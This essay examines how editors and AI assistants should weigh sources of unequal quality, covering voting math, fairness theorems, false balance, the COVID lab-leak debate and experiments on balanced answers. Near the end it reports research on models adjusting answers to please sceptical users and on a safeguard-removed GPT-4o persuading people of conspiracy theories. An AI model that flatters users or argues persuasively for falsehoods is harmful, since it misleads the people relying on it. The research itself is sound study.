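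To test the supply explanation, researchers would need periods or countries in which most viral falsehoods favour the left. If conservatives then became the more accurate side, supply would be the main cause. Repeating Garrett and Bond's survey across several changes of government would be a good start, since all their data come from six months of Trump's first presidency. Paying participants for correct answers would help show whether they believe what they say or are just expressing support for their party.

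Leaders' influence is easier to test directly. Researchers can show people the same claim, attributed at random to a party leader or to no one, or survey people repeatedly before and after a leader starts making the claim. If belief rises only afterwards, and mostly among the leader's supporters, the leader probably caused the rise.

Testing the strategic explanation requires evidence about publishers rather than audiences. Researchers could follow outlets over time and check whether they publish more false stories after losing readers or after the party they support loses an election, and whether rival outlets then do the same. Records of what sold best before an outlet changed its output would also help show how far the supply of false news follows demand.

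## What equal weight costs in theory, and when weaker sources help

Whatever makes one side's information less accurate, an editor or an AI assistant still has to combine sources of unequal quality. Giving them all the same weight can reduce accuracy a good deal or increase it somewhat. The effect depends on how much the sources differ in quality and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Three sources and one question

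Suppose an AI assistant has to say whether a state counted more than 1,000 ineligible postal ballots last year, and finds three sources. One is right about such questions 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. They make their mistakes independently, and the assistant gives whichever answer at least two of them support. If the sources' accuracies are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that this answer is right is

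p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

which comes to 79.2%. The assistant would do better to ignore the two weaker sources and be right 90% of the time.

The weaker sources change the answer only when they agree with each other and disagree with the best one. They correct its mistake in 3.6% of cases (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) and overrule its correct answer in 14.4% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4), so equal voting lowers accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

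When three sources have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker ones correct the best source's mistake in 9.8% of cases and overrule its correct answer in 7.2%. An equal vote is therefore right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the best source alone. Equal weighting doesn't always sacrifice accuracy for fairness, and among sources of similar quality it may be the most accurate rule.

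The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). A source with accuracy p should get a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

This follows from Bayes' theorem. A "yes" from a source with accuracy p multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so if yes and no start out equally likely, the assistant can add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

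With natural logarithms, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give weights of 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. In the first example, the two weaker sources have a combined weight of 0.81, less than the best source's 2.20, so the assistant always follows the best source and is right 90% of the time. In the second, the weaker two have a combined weight of 1.69, more than the best source's 1.39, so together they can outvote it, as they can with equal weights. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

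Nitzan and Paroush call their rule "neutral", meaning that it treats the two possible answers alike. Because the rule treats the sources differently, it is close to equal-standard neutrality.

An editor who can't calculate exact weights may not need them. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out when the best weights give the same result as a simple majority, either of the whole group or of its most competent members. Suppose three sources have an accuracy of 0.9 and two have an accuracy of 0.6. An equal vote among all five is right 94.3% of the time. An equal vote among the best three is right 97.2% of the time, and exact weights would do no better, so in this case the editor only has to decide which sources are accurate enough to include.

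Weighting sources by their estimated accuracy can be worse than weighting them equally if the estimates are biased. If raters score three sources at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 when the true accuracy of each is 0.7, an assistant that follows the top-rated source will be right 70% of the time, while an equal vote would have been right 78.4% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers decision makers who think one mistake is worse than the other, and who may need more than a bare majority. For example, an editor may think it much worse to print a false accusation than to miss a true one.

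### Sources that share their mistakes

All of this assumes that the sources err independently. If the two sources with accuracy 0.7 always err together, because both copy the same press release, they win every vote and the result is right only 70% of the time. Counting them as one source with a weight of 0.85 fixes this, because the source with accuracy 0.8 then outweighs them. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* identifies the best rule for cases of total dependence like this one.

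Even partial dependence can make the equal vote do worse than the best source alone. This happens once the weaker pair copy the same report on more than about 21% of questions, if they work separately on the rest. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of support. Ten articles for ending postal voting could all go back to one campaigner's claim.

Highly rated outlets may share mistakes too. They often use the same news agencies, attend the same official briefings and call the same experts. It is hard to say how often this leads them to make the same error, because source ratings score each outlet separately and don't record which errors outlets share.

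Shared mistakes among good outlets lead mainly to overconfidence. Suppose three outlets with an accuracy of 0.9 all say yes. If they worked independently, the odds of yes are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all three relied on one official, there is only one source and the probability is 90%. A "no" from an independent source with an accuracy of 0.7 should then lower it to 79%. The assistant should still answer yes, but less firmly, and somebody should check the claim. So a weaker source can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer.

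A weaker source helps only if it has looked at the facts for itself. If an outlet contradicts the mainstream press whatever the facts are, its disagreement carries no information.

### Equal space with and without a quality test

Most editors choose articles to draw on rather than count votes. If they give each side equal space, the loss of accuracy depends on whether they test articles for quality first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 100 articles. On side A, 80 pass a quality test, and on side B, 40 do. Of the articles that pass, 95% are accurate, compared with 50% of those that fail.

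| Rule | Articles from A | Articles from B | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space, no test | 100 | 100 | 77% |
| Test alone | 80 | 40 | 95% |
| Test plus equal space | 40 | 40 | 95% |

Equal space without a test lowers accuracy by 18 points, mostly because only 68% of the articles in side B's half are accurate. The test alone removes the loss but gives side A twice as much space as side B. With both the test and equal space, the summary is accurate and even, but 40 good articles from side A go unused. Someone writing a page about postal voting will hardly notice, but a developer collecting text to train a language model would lose a third of the usable material.

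The conflict returns when a view appears only in failing sources. In this example, if s is the share of the room that goes to failing articles, the accuracy of the whole is

0.95 − 0.45s.

Giving such a view a tenth of the space lowers accuracy to 90.5%, and giving it half lowers it to 72.5%. Leaving it out keeps accuracy at 95%, but readers won't learn that the view exists. No choice of articles avoids this tradeoff. The editor must either check the claims one by one, which takes time, or report them without endorsing them.

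When good outlets don't report a claim, that is some evidence against it, but much weaker evidence if they haven't looked into it. Suppose a claim in a failing article is as likely to be true as false, and good outlets pick up 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. A claim they haven't picked up then has a 10% chance of being true. If they are reluctant to cover the subject and pick up only 40% of the true claims, that chance rises to 40%.

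### Why one standard and equal outcomes conflict

If more of side A's articles are good, more of them will pass a test that is the same for both sides. To get equal numbers, the editor has to treat articles of the same quality differently. In the example above, the editor accepts every passing article from side B but only half of those from side A. An author on side A could fairly complain that the editor would have used an equally good article for the other side.

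Researchers have studied this conflict in automated decisions about people, such as scores for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Let a be the share of a side's articles that are accurate, t the share of accurate articles that pass the test, and f the share of inaccurate articles that pass. Then

pass rate = ta + f(1 − a).

If t and f are the same for both sides, their pass rates differ by (t − f)(a_A − a_B). This difference is zero only if the sides are equally accurate or the test is useless (t = f).

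A theorem that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 is less obvious. It concerns v, the share of passing articles that are accurate, and says that

f = [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t.

If v is the same for both sides but a is not, then t and f can't both be the same unless the test passes no inaccurate articles. Except in that case, a pass can mean the same thing on both sides only if the test has different error rates for each.

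In the invented example, side A has 86 accurate articles and 14 inaccurate ones, while side B has 68 accurate and 32 inaccurate. The test fails 10 of side A's accurate articles (12%) and 30 of side B's (44%). It passes 4 of side A's inaccurate articles (29%) and 2 of side B's (6%). Both kinds of mistake favour side A, even though 95% of the passing articles on each side are accurate and nobody designed the test to hurt side B.

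The side with worse sources can reasonably complain even about an honest test. The complaint is strongest when the test scores whole outlets, because a careful article can then fail on account of the outlet's other articles. An editor who could recognise every accurate article would end up with 86 from one side and 68 from the other, a ratio of about 5 to 4, whereas the outlet test produced a ratio of 2 to 1.

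Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about scores that express probabilities. Such scores can't mean the same thing in both groups, give accurate items the same average score in both groups, and do the same for inaccurate items, unless the groups are equally accurate or the scores are perfect predictions. The result applies to a language model that estimates how likely an article is to be right, and less directly to NewsGuard's points, which aren't probabilities.

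Neither theorem determines which kind of equality an editor should give up. Both also take the facts about accuracy as given, so they can't be used to detect bias in whoever supplied those facts.

### Gerken's answer to the conflict between balance and reliability

The calculations so far assume that a writer who uses a source repeats its claims as true. A writer can also report a claim and tell readers how well supported it is. Gerken uses this option to reconcile his two ideals of balanced and reliable reporting, mentioned at the start.

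Gerken argues that the ideal of balanced reporting can produce false balance, and that the ideal of reliable reporting is too strict because it rules out every hypothesis that doesn't yet have a reliable basis. Scientists value new ideas before anyone has tested them, and they investigate unlikely possibilities in order to exclude them, as when they check a drug for a side effect that nobody expects. A minority may also raise a good question without having the means to study it. Gerken would still require some minimum standard, but thinks it could depend on whether a hypothesis might become well supported.

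Under the revised rule, reporters should, whenever feasible, present opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the kind and strength of scientific support for each. Reporters can do this because scientific support comes in degrees and scientists can usually explain what it consists of. Gerken's main example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A good report describes the 1998 study of 12 children behind the claim, explains what was wrong with it, and compares it with later studies of very large numbers of children, so readers learn about both hypotheses and why one of them failed.

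Gerken prefers explaining the evidence to reporting only that most experts agree, since some readers may take talk of a consensus as a political signal. (How audiences actually respond is a matter for experiments.)

This is a good way to keep a weak view in a summary without vouching for it. In effect, it applies one standard both to which claims a writer includes and to how the writer describes them. But it doesn't settle how much room each view gets, or which views need mentioning at all. Gerken says that a story about tectonic plates can leave out the view that the Earth is flat.

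The rule is also harder to follow outside science. Medical researchers broadly agree that a large controlled trial is better evidence than a few cases. For a claim about ineligible ballots, the evidence might be an audit, a court ruling and sworn statements, and the two sides may disagree about which to trust most. Gerken admits that even in science, reporters often lack the space or expertise to explain the evidence well.

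### When disagreement is evidence

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for AI systems, one of which is to present all reasonable viewpoints. They warn that this may make less credible views look equally valid, and cite the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey (2022), who call the underlying mistake bothsiderism.

In Aikin and Casey's example, one person believes in twelve gods and another believes in none. An onlooker who knows nothing about the subject decides that the truth must lie in the middle, so there are probably six. The onlooker would make the same mistake by suspending judgment or insisting that the debate go on. In each case, the onlooker infers from the continuing disagreement that the evidence must be mixed or incomplete, and then concludes that everyone should be cautious about what to believe and do.

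Aikin and Casey accept that this reasoning is sometimes sound. If well-informed people have argued in good faith for years without agreeing, the question probably is hard. The reasoning fails when bad faith or incompetence better explains the dispute. Their main example is Amy Coney Barrett's US Supreme Court confirmation hearing. She agreed that smoking causes cancer but declined to say whether climate change was happening, partly because it was a contentious matter of public debate.

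We can illustrate the strength of the evidence with numbers, which are again invented. Suppose people publicly dispute 95% of open questions but only 5% of settled questions that have no political importance. Hearing a dispute about a non-political question should then raise the probability that it is open from 50% to 95%. But if people also dispute 80% of settled questions that matter politically, hearing a dispute about a political question should raise that probability only to 54%, because people would probably dispute the question even if it were settled.

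The mistake also rewards bad behaviour. A believer in twelve gods who expects the onlooker to split the difference can gain by claiming twenty-four. Someone with no new evidence can stay in the debate by refusing to concede, which Aikin and Casey compare to free riding. And where doubt leads to inaction, anyone who prefers the status quo only has to keep the question unsettled. Equal-space neutrality is vulnerable to all three tactics because it gives each side half the space however weak its case is.

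An outsider has to know whether a dispute is well informed before deciding how much weight to give it. Someone who can't judge the evidence has to judge the people arguing instead, which leads back to source ratings and whether the raters are fair. Aikin and Casey have shown that disagreement alone isn't enough to show that a controversy is real, but their account doesn't much help a layperson tell a real controversy from a manufactured one.

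### Mill's case for hearing error

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument for hearing views that seem wrong. The rejected view may be true, and Mill held that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". It may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will forget the reasons for what they believe and hold the truth as a mere prejudice. Mill also thought people should hear objections from someone who believes them, since a teacher who disagrees will tend to present them weakly.

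This argument supports including a view but gives little guidance on how much room it should get. It also doesn't favour poor sources, because Mill wanted people to face the strongest version of an opposing case. An editor who follows him would look for the view's ablest defender and ignore the sloppiest articles. Hearing an error isn't enough to bring the benefits, since someone who reads a false claim without any reply to it hasn't had to think about the reasons on either side.

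An editor with limited space can leave out an unlikely claim without claiming to be infallible, since readers can find it elsewhere. This defence weakens as more editors use the same test. If search engines, platforms and AI assistants all rely on the same few ratings, a claim that fails the test may be hard to find anywhere, and no competitor will choose differently and expose a mistake. Mill's argument therefore applies better to the rules of a whole information system than to one editor's choice of articles.

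Aikin and Casey reply that people abuse this openness. If excluding any view is a sign of dogmatism, anyone can keep demanding a place in the discussion. Mill's argument needs some limit, such as asking for new evidence before reopening a settled question.

### The laboratory-leak hypothesis of COVID-19

The best-known recent example of a view that respectable sources dismissed too early is the claim that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, China. Most virologists thought, and still think, that the virus passed to people from animals.

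The experts were less certain at first than they later sounded. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, held a call with prominent scientists on February 1, 2020, and noted that "there was not total agreement" about the virus's origin, according to Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026). About six weeks later, several scientists published a letter rejecting the laboratory explanation. Rolling Stone reported that the letter did much to make even factual questions about an accident seem like a conspiracy theory. Al Jazeera's *COVID-19 origin still ‘inconclusive’ after years-long WHO study* recounts that a joint mission of the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a leak "extremely unlikely" in March 2021, and that critics then faulted the mission for its lack of access and for not taking the idea seriously.

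By January 2024 Fauci had told a congressional committee that the lab leak hypothesis was not a conspiracy theory, according to AllSides' *Lab Leak Is Not a Conspiracy Theory, Anthony Fauci Concedes* (2024).

Some government analysts had taken a laboratory origin seriously much earlier. *Document Index* (2026), which lists the records that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in June 2026, includes a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report dated May 27, 2020. The analysts named four conditions for a laboratory origin, including access to a closely related virus and lapses in safety. According to the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, they argued that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the necessary capabilities and research, but they didn't conclude that a leak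 had occurred.

That report was secret, so an editor in 2020 couldn't have cited it. A view can be missing from good public sources because the people with the best access aren't allowed to publish.

The origin of COVID-19 is still an open question, though the published scientific evidence favours a spillover from animals. WHO (2025) reported that its panel of 27 experts found "the weight of available evidence" suggests such a spillover, either directly from bats or through another species. China had not handed over early genetic sequences or information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories. According to Science-Based Medicine, 23 of the 27 members again judged a local spillover the most likely origin in a later review, and noted that 60% of the early cases from late 2019 were directly linked to the Huanan seafood market.

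Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two more kinds of evidence. The earliest known cases clustered around the market, and a 2024 study found that the virus and animals that can catch it were in the same part of the market. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a laboratory leak would lead to such clustering. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

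US intelligence agencies are more divided. In January 2025 the CIA changed its assessment to say a laboratory origin was "more likely", joining the FBI and the Department of Energy, while other agencies still favoured natural exposure (Bloomberg Law, *CIA Shifts View on Covid-19 Cause to Lab Leak 'More Likely'*, 2025). The CIA had only low confidence in this judgment and still considered both origins plausible. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), by contrast, calls a leak the "true origins" of the disease.

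The scientists and the agencies have relied partly on different evidence. WHO's director-general said in 2025 that neither WHO nor its panel had seen other governments' intelligence reports or the data behind them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The agencies' dissent could therefore be informative even if their judgment is less reliable than the virologists', but outsiders can't tell how informative while the records are secret. A retired CIA officer rejects the intelligence office's claim that it can't release more, arguing that reports on the origin remained readable after redaction (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

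The case shows that many experts treated an open possibility as a settled falsehood, which was a mistake even if the virus came from the market. It doesn't show that the low-rated outlets were right. Giving both explanations equal space would also have been a mistake. As Fauci wrote in his notes, two explanations can both be possible without being "equally probable". Gerken's rule fits the case well, since a writer could have described the evidence for the market, the lack of an infected animal and the missing Chinese records, and given readers a fair idea of the odds.

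Some experts still prefer to exclude the leak claim. Four panel members didn't sign the later review, three of them in protest that it discussed a leak at all, because they thought no evidence supported one. Steven Novella, who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, also thinks there is no evidence for a leak, but argues that a scientific report should address such a popular claim directly.

People also use "the lab leak" to mean different claims. A natural virus could have escaped from a laboratory by accident, or scientists could have altered the virus first. The panel found no evidence that experimental manipulation was a more likely explanation than natural mutation or recombination. Rejecting one claim is no reason to reject the other, and an editor who gave both the same verdict would probably get at least one wrong.

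The same applies to the accusations politicians have added. When Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released the June 2026 files, she claimed that Fauci had funded the research that "sparked COVID". DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, checked this claim against the files. US money did reach coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, but none of the documents identifies a virus from that research that became the pandemic virus. DiResta considers a laboratory accident plausible but Gabbard's accusation unproven. An equal-space rule that recognised only two sides would group the possibility of an accident and Gabbard's accusation on the same side.

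One case can't show how often exclusion goes wrong. People remember the laboratory leak claim because respectable sources had to reopen the question, while few keep count of the false claims that the same caution excluded. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to take a large sample of the claims a quality test excluded in a given year and check several years later how many had held up.

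## Experiments on presenting both sides

Gerken's rule, that reporters should present opposing hypotheses along with the support for each, works only if readers take that support into account. Psychologists have tested whether readers do this, mainly on factual questions that science has settled. On questions of value, the best evidence comes from a large study that measured whether people on each side approved of AI answers.

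### Balanced articles about vaccines and autism

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One had claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one had only the claims against it, one had only the claims for it, and one was about something else. People who read the article with both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

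Statistically, the belief that experts were divided accounted for the balanced article's effect on readers' certainty. But Dixon and Clarke randomized only which article each person read, so readers may have become unsure first and then assumed that the experts were unsure too.

A companion experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), used the same four kinds of article with 320 undergraduates. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

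The effects are probably modest. When planning the experiments in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) assumed an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, based on earlier research on false balance. With an effect that size, a random reader of the balanced article would be less certain than a random reader of a comparison article about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

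Some studies find that balance has mixed effects on readers' certainty. Koehler (2016) describes two in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* In one, citing contrary research affected how certain readers thought the science was, but quoting a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In the other, pairs of disagreeing articles made people less certain about one scientific issue and more certain about another.

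The readers may not have made a mistake, because disagreement is some evidence for people who have no other information, as Terzian argues. An experiment can show that balance distorts judgment only if it gives people the information they need to correct for it.

### Conflicting quotes next to exact counts

Koehler did this by telling all participants how expert opinion was divided. In the first set of experiments, people saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Critics had largely praised five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, each labeled as such.

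The conflicting excerpts made people worse at separating the good films from the mediocre ones. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two versions of the experiment, and 0.59 in a third that made participants rate each excerpt before going on. The analysis left out people who barely separated the two groups, which may have made the effect look smaller. In the third version, people who read the conflicting excerpts also thought the critics agreed less in general, by about 1.1 standard deviations.

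Koehler then ran an experiment on economics, with 393 people in the final sample. Each saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel mostly agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel economy rules (93% agreed and 2% disagreed), but it was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

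One question was how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion. Anyone could have worked this out from the table. For the carbon tax it is

0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87,

and for the minimum wage about 0.35. The quotes change neither answer. Yet people who read them saw considerably less agreement on the two issues where the economists mostly agreed, and about the same amount on the two where they didn't. They were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. The difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement, and one of the three measures of agreement showed no clear effect.

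Koehler offers several explanations. People may forget that the dissenter was chosen for dissenting, they may take two opinions to represent two equal camps, or the conflict may simply make them less confident. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Koehler also avoided subjects on which most people have strong views, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a political dispute.

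### What a weight-of-evidence statement repairs

A weight-of-evidence statement tells the audience how the evidence or expert opinion divides between the positions shown. Koehler's participants had a very precise one and still misjudged how expert opinion divided. Such statements appear to have worked much better in other experiments.

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) had people read arguments against the scientific consensus, either alone or together with the consensus view. The contrarian arguments lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Estimates did not fall among people who afterwards read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*,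 the researchers called the statement a promising way to report expert agreement while "allowing for fringe voices to be heard".

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured a similar effect. They divided 714 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a mock news article in which climate scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists rejected it. Before the article, some read that studies had found 97% agreement among scientists, some read how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate to confuse the public, and some read both. Everyone then estimated the level of scientific agreement.

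| What people read | Estimated scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% |
| 97% statement, then article | 86.1% |
| Warning about false debates, then article | 70.0% |
| Both, then article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate by 5.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and had the greatest effect on strong supporters of free markets. The warning brought the estimate back to where it would have been without the article, and the 97% statement raised it far above that.

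These results are compatible with Koehler's. A statement of the consensus tells most people something they didn't know, and this gain can easily exceed the loss from a balanced article. Everyone Koehler compared had the statement, so the comparison showed only the loss. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the 97% statement without the article, so we can't tell how much higher than 86.1% the estimate would have been without it.

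People also repeat a figure they have been given more readily than they change their views. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, neither the balanced article nor the 97% statement significantly affected acceptance of human-caused warming or support for climate policy. Rode et al. (2021) find the same pattern in the wider research on climate, where messages about the consensus fairly reliably raise estimates of expert agreement but have a less clear effect on other attitudes.

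Messages about scientific consensus may do more for vaccines. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, the 163 people who read about the medical consensus were less inclined to believe that vaccines are linked to autism, and more supportive of vaccination, than the 43 who did not. But this experiment didn't pair the message with a balanced article.

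Researchers haven't settled whether such statements work equally well on both political sides. In Cook and colleagues' data, the 97% statement narrowed the gap between supporters and opponents of free markets in how much scientific agreement they perceived. But they also cite earlier research in which strong free-market supporters in the United States became less accepting of climate change after reading about the consensus. Editors therefore can't rule out that adding such a statement will backfire with some political groups.

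Wording and presentation also seem to matter. Koehler reports that in one earlier study, vague statements, such as saying that an expert holds a minority view, didn't entirely remove the effect of false balance. In another, exact numbers worked better when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists.

Outside the laboratory, people may miss a statement of expert agreement in a news report. The Open University describes surveys taken during the British scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The share of people who thought the research was equally divided rose from 39% in April to 53% in October, even though some reports said that most medical experts considered the vaccine safe. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the balanced coverage.

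### Outnumbering deniers in a debate

A broadcaster could convey the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from the better-supported side. Schmid and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 887 people in total, nearly all of them German university students. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate in which a denier attacked the vaccine's safety and the health authorities' honesty. The panel had either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier.

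The debate damaged people's attitudes towards the vaccine and their intention to get it, and outnumbering the deniers didn't reliably reduce the damage. Most participants noticed the imbalance, and about 80% in the second experiment remembered exactly how many guests were on each side. In the first two experiments, only one guest per side spoke. In the third, all the guests spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them. This is evidence that the number of guests matters little, but it doesn't show what would happen if one side had more time or more arguments.

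Two other things did help. One was a rebuttal by an advocate. The other, tested in the second and third experiments, was a warning before the debate about how false balance can mislead. Their published test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much damage each prevented. Let F₁ be the statistic for the average fall in, say, the intention to get vaccinated, and F₂ the statistic for the difference in that fall with and without the remedy. If the groups are about the same size, both statistics divide by the same measure of noise, so

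r = √(F₂ ÷ F₁)

is half the difference divided by the average fall. For an average fall of M, people without the remedy fall by M(1 + r) and people with it by M(1 − r), so the remedy prevents a share of the damage equal to 2r ÷ (1 + r).

For intention in the second experiment, the warning has F₂ = 14.75 and F₁ = 156.64. This makes r about 0.31 and the share prevented about 47%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

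| Outcome | Warning, exp. 2 | Warning, exp. 3 | Rebuttal, exp. 2 | Rebuttal, exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the vaccine | 35% | 17% | 55% | 77% |
| Intention to get it | 47% | 43% | 63% | 88% |
| Confidence in it | 50% | 55% | 82% | about 100% |

The 17% could be due to chance. So roughly half or more of the damage remained after the warning, and usually less remained after a rebuttal. This somewhat supports Mill's view that people should hear an error together with the reply to it. But neither remedy was a sentence about how the evidence divides. Educated students judging an imaginary disease may also be easier to persuade than people with a settled opinion about a real one.

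### Approval of AI answers on value questions

When evidence can't settle a dispute, a balanced answer can't misrepresent the consensus, because none exists. Experiments can instead measure whether people on both sides accept the answer, as Stray and colleagues did for equal-approval neutrality.

The study used 20 controversial US issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, each paired with a standard survey question that divides people, such as whether abortion should be legal. It also used ten questions per issue taken from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heated. Five AI models (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered each of these questions in their usual way. GPT also wrote three more answers to each question, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence acknowledging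 reasonable disagreement. This made 1,600 answers in total.

The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
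|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Liberals' and conservatives' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. Every model's usual answers, except Grok's, pleased liberals more than conservatives.

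Stray and colleagues call their rule for picking the neutral answer maximum equal approval. In its general form, it is

y* = arg min f(s₁(y), s₂(y)), for y on the Pareto frontier,

where f is some measure of imbalance between the two sides' approval scores. On average, Grok's usual answers are as evenly approved as the balanced ones, but the balanced ones do better under the rule because both sides prefer them.

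Stray and colleagues used the plain gap, |s₁ − s₂|, for f. They could also have used the ratio of the scores, or chosen the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. If an answer on the frontier has equal approval from both sides, it is best by all these measures. Only one such level of approval is possible, because an answer with a higher equal score would remove a lower one from the frontier. With only a few answers, there may be no exact tie, and then the choice of f can matter. For example, if one answer scores 0.50 and 0.60 and another scores 0.70 and 0.55, the first has the smaller gap, but the second has higher approval from its less satisfied side. In the study, the measures gave similar results.

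The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer was neutral on more than 15%. So giving both sides equal space was usually a good way to get equal approval. It worked less well on issues where people objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when the answer was balanced instead of conservative, and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police budgets when it was balanced instead of liberal.

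These results are not evidence about accuracy, because the study deliberately left out purely factual disputes. Even an answer about the minimum wage has to include claims about jobs that most readers can't check. Using the same balanced format for whether the climate is warming would produce false balance, perhaps with high approval from both sides.

### Whether models retreat when users express doubt

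AI models often adjust their answers to please the user, so they might present settled science as an open debate when the user sounds sceptical. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this using 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). Each question had neutral, worried, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical versions.

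No model shifted to false balance. On climate change, Llama used phrases asserting the consensus nearly three times as often with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen asserted it somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers hardly changed. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but when another model compared pairs of Llama's answers, it also judged the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of cases.

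Mistral may have stayed steady merely because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to identify from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at most 72% of the time for Mistral.

However, Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when users were sceptical. When users grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly, and Qwen became less assertive overall. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones most people use. Cheon tested how models respond to a user's doubt, but not what happens when a developer instructs a model to be politically neutral.

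### How well models argue for false claims

A model that must make the best case for each side will sometimes have to argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how persuasive a model is when it does this. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false and 2% true.

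The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with its safeguards removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. Arguing for the truth was therefore no more persuasive on average, although arguing against the theory more often produced very large changes in belief.

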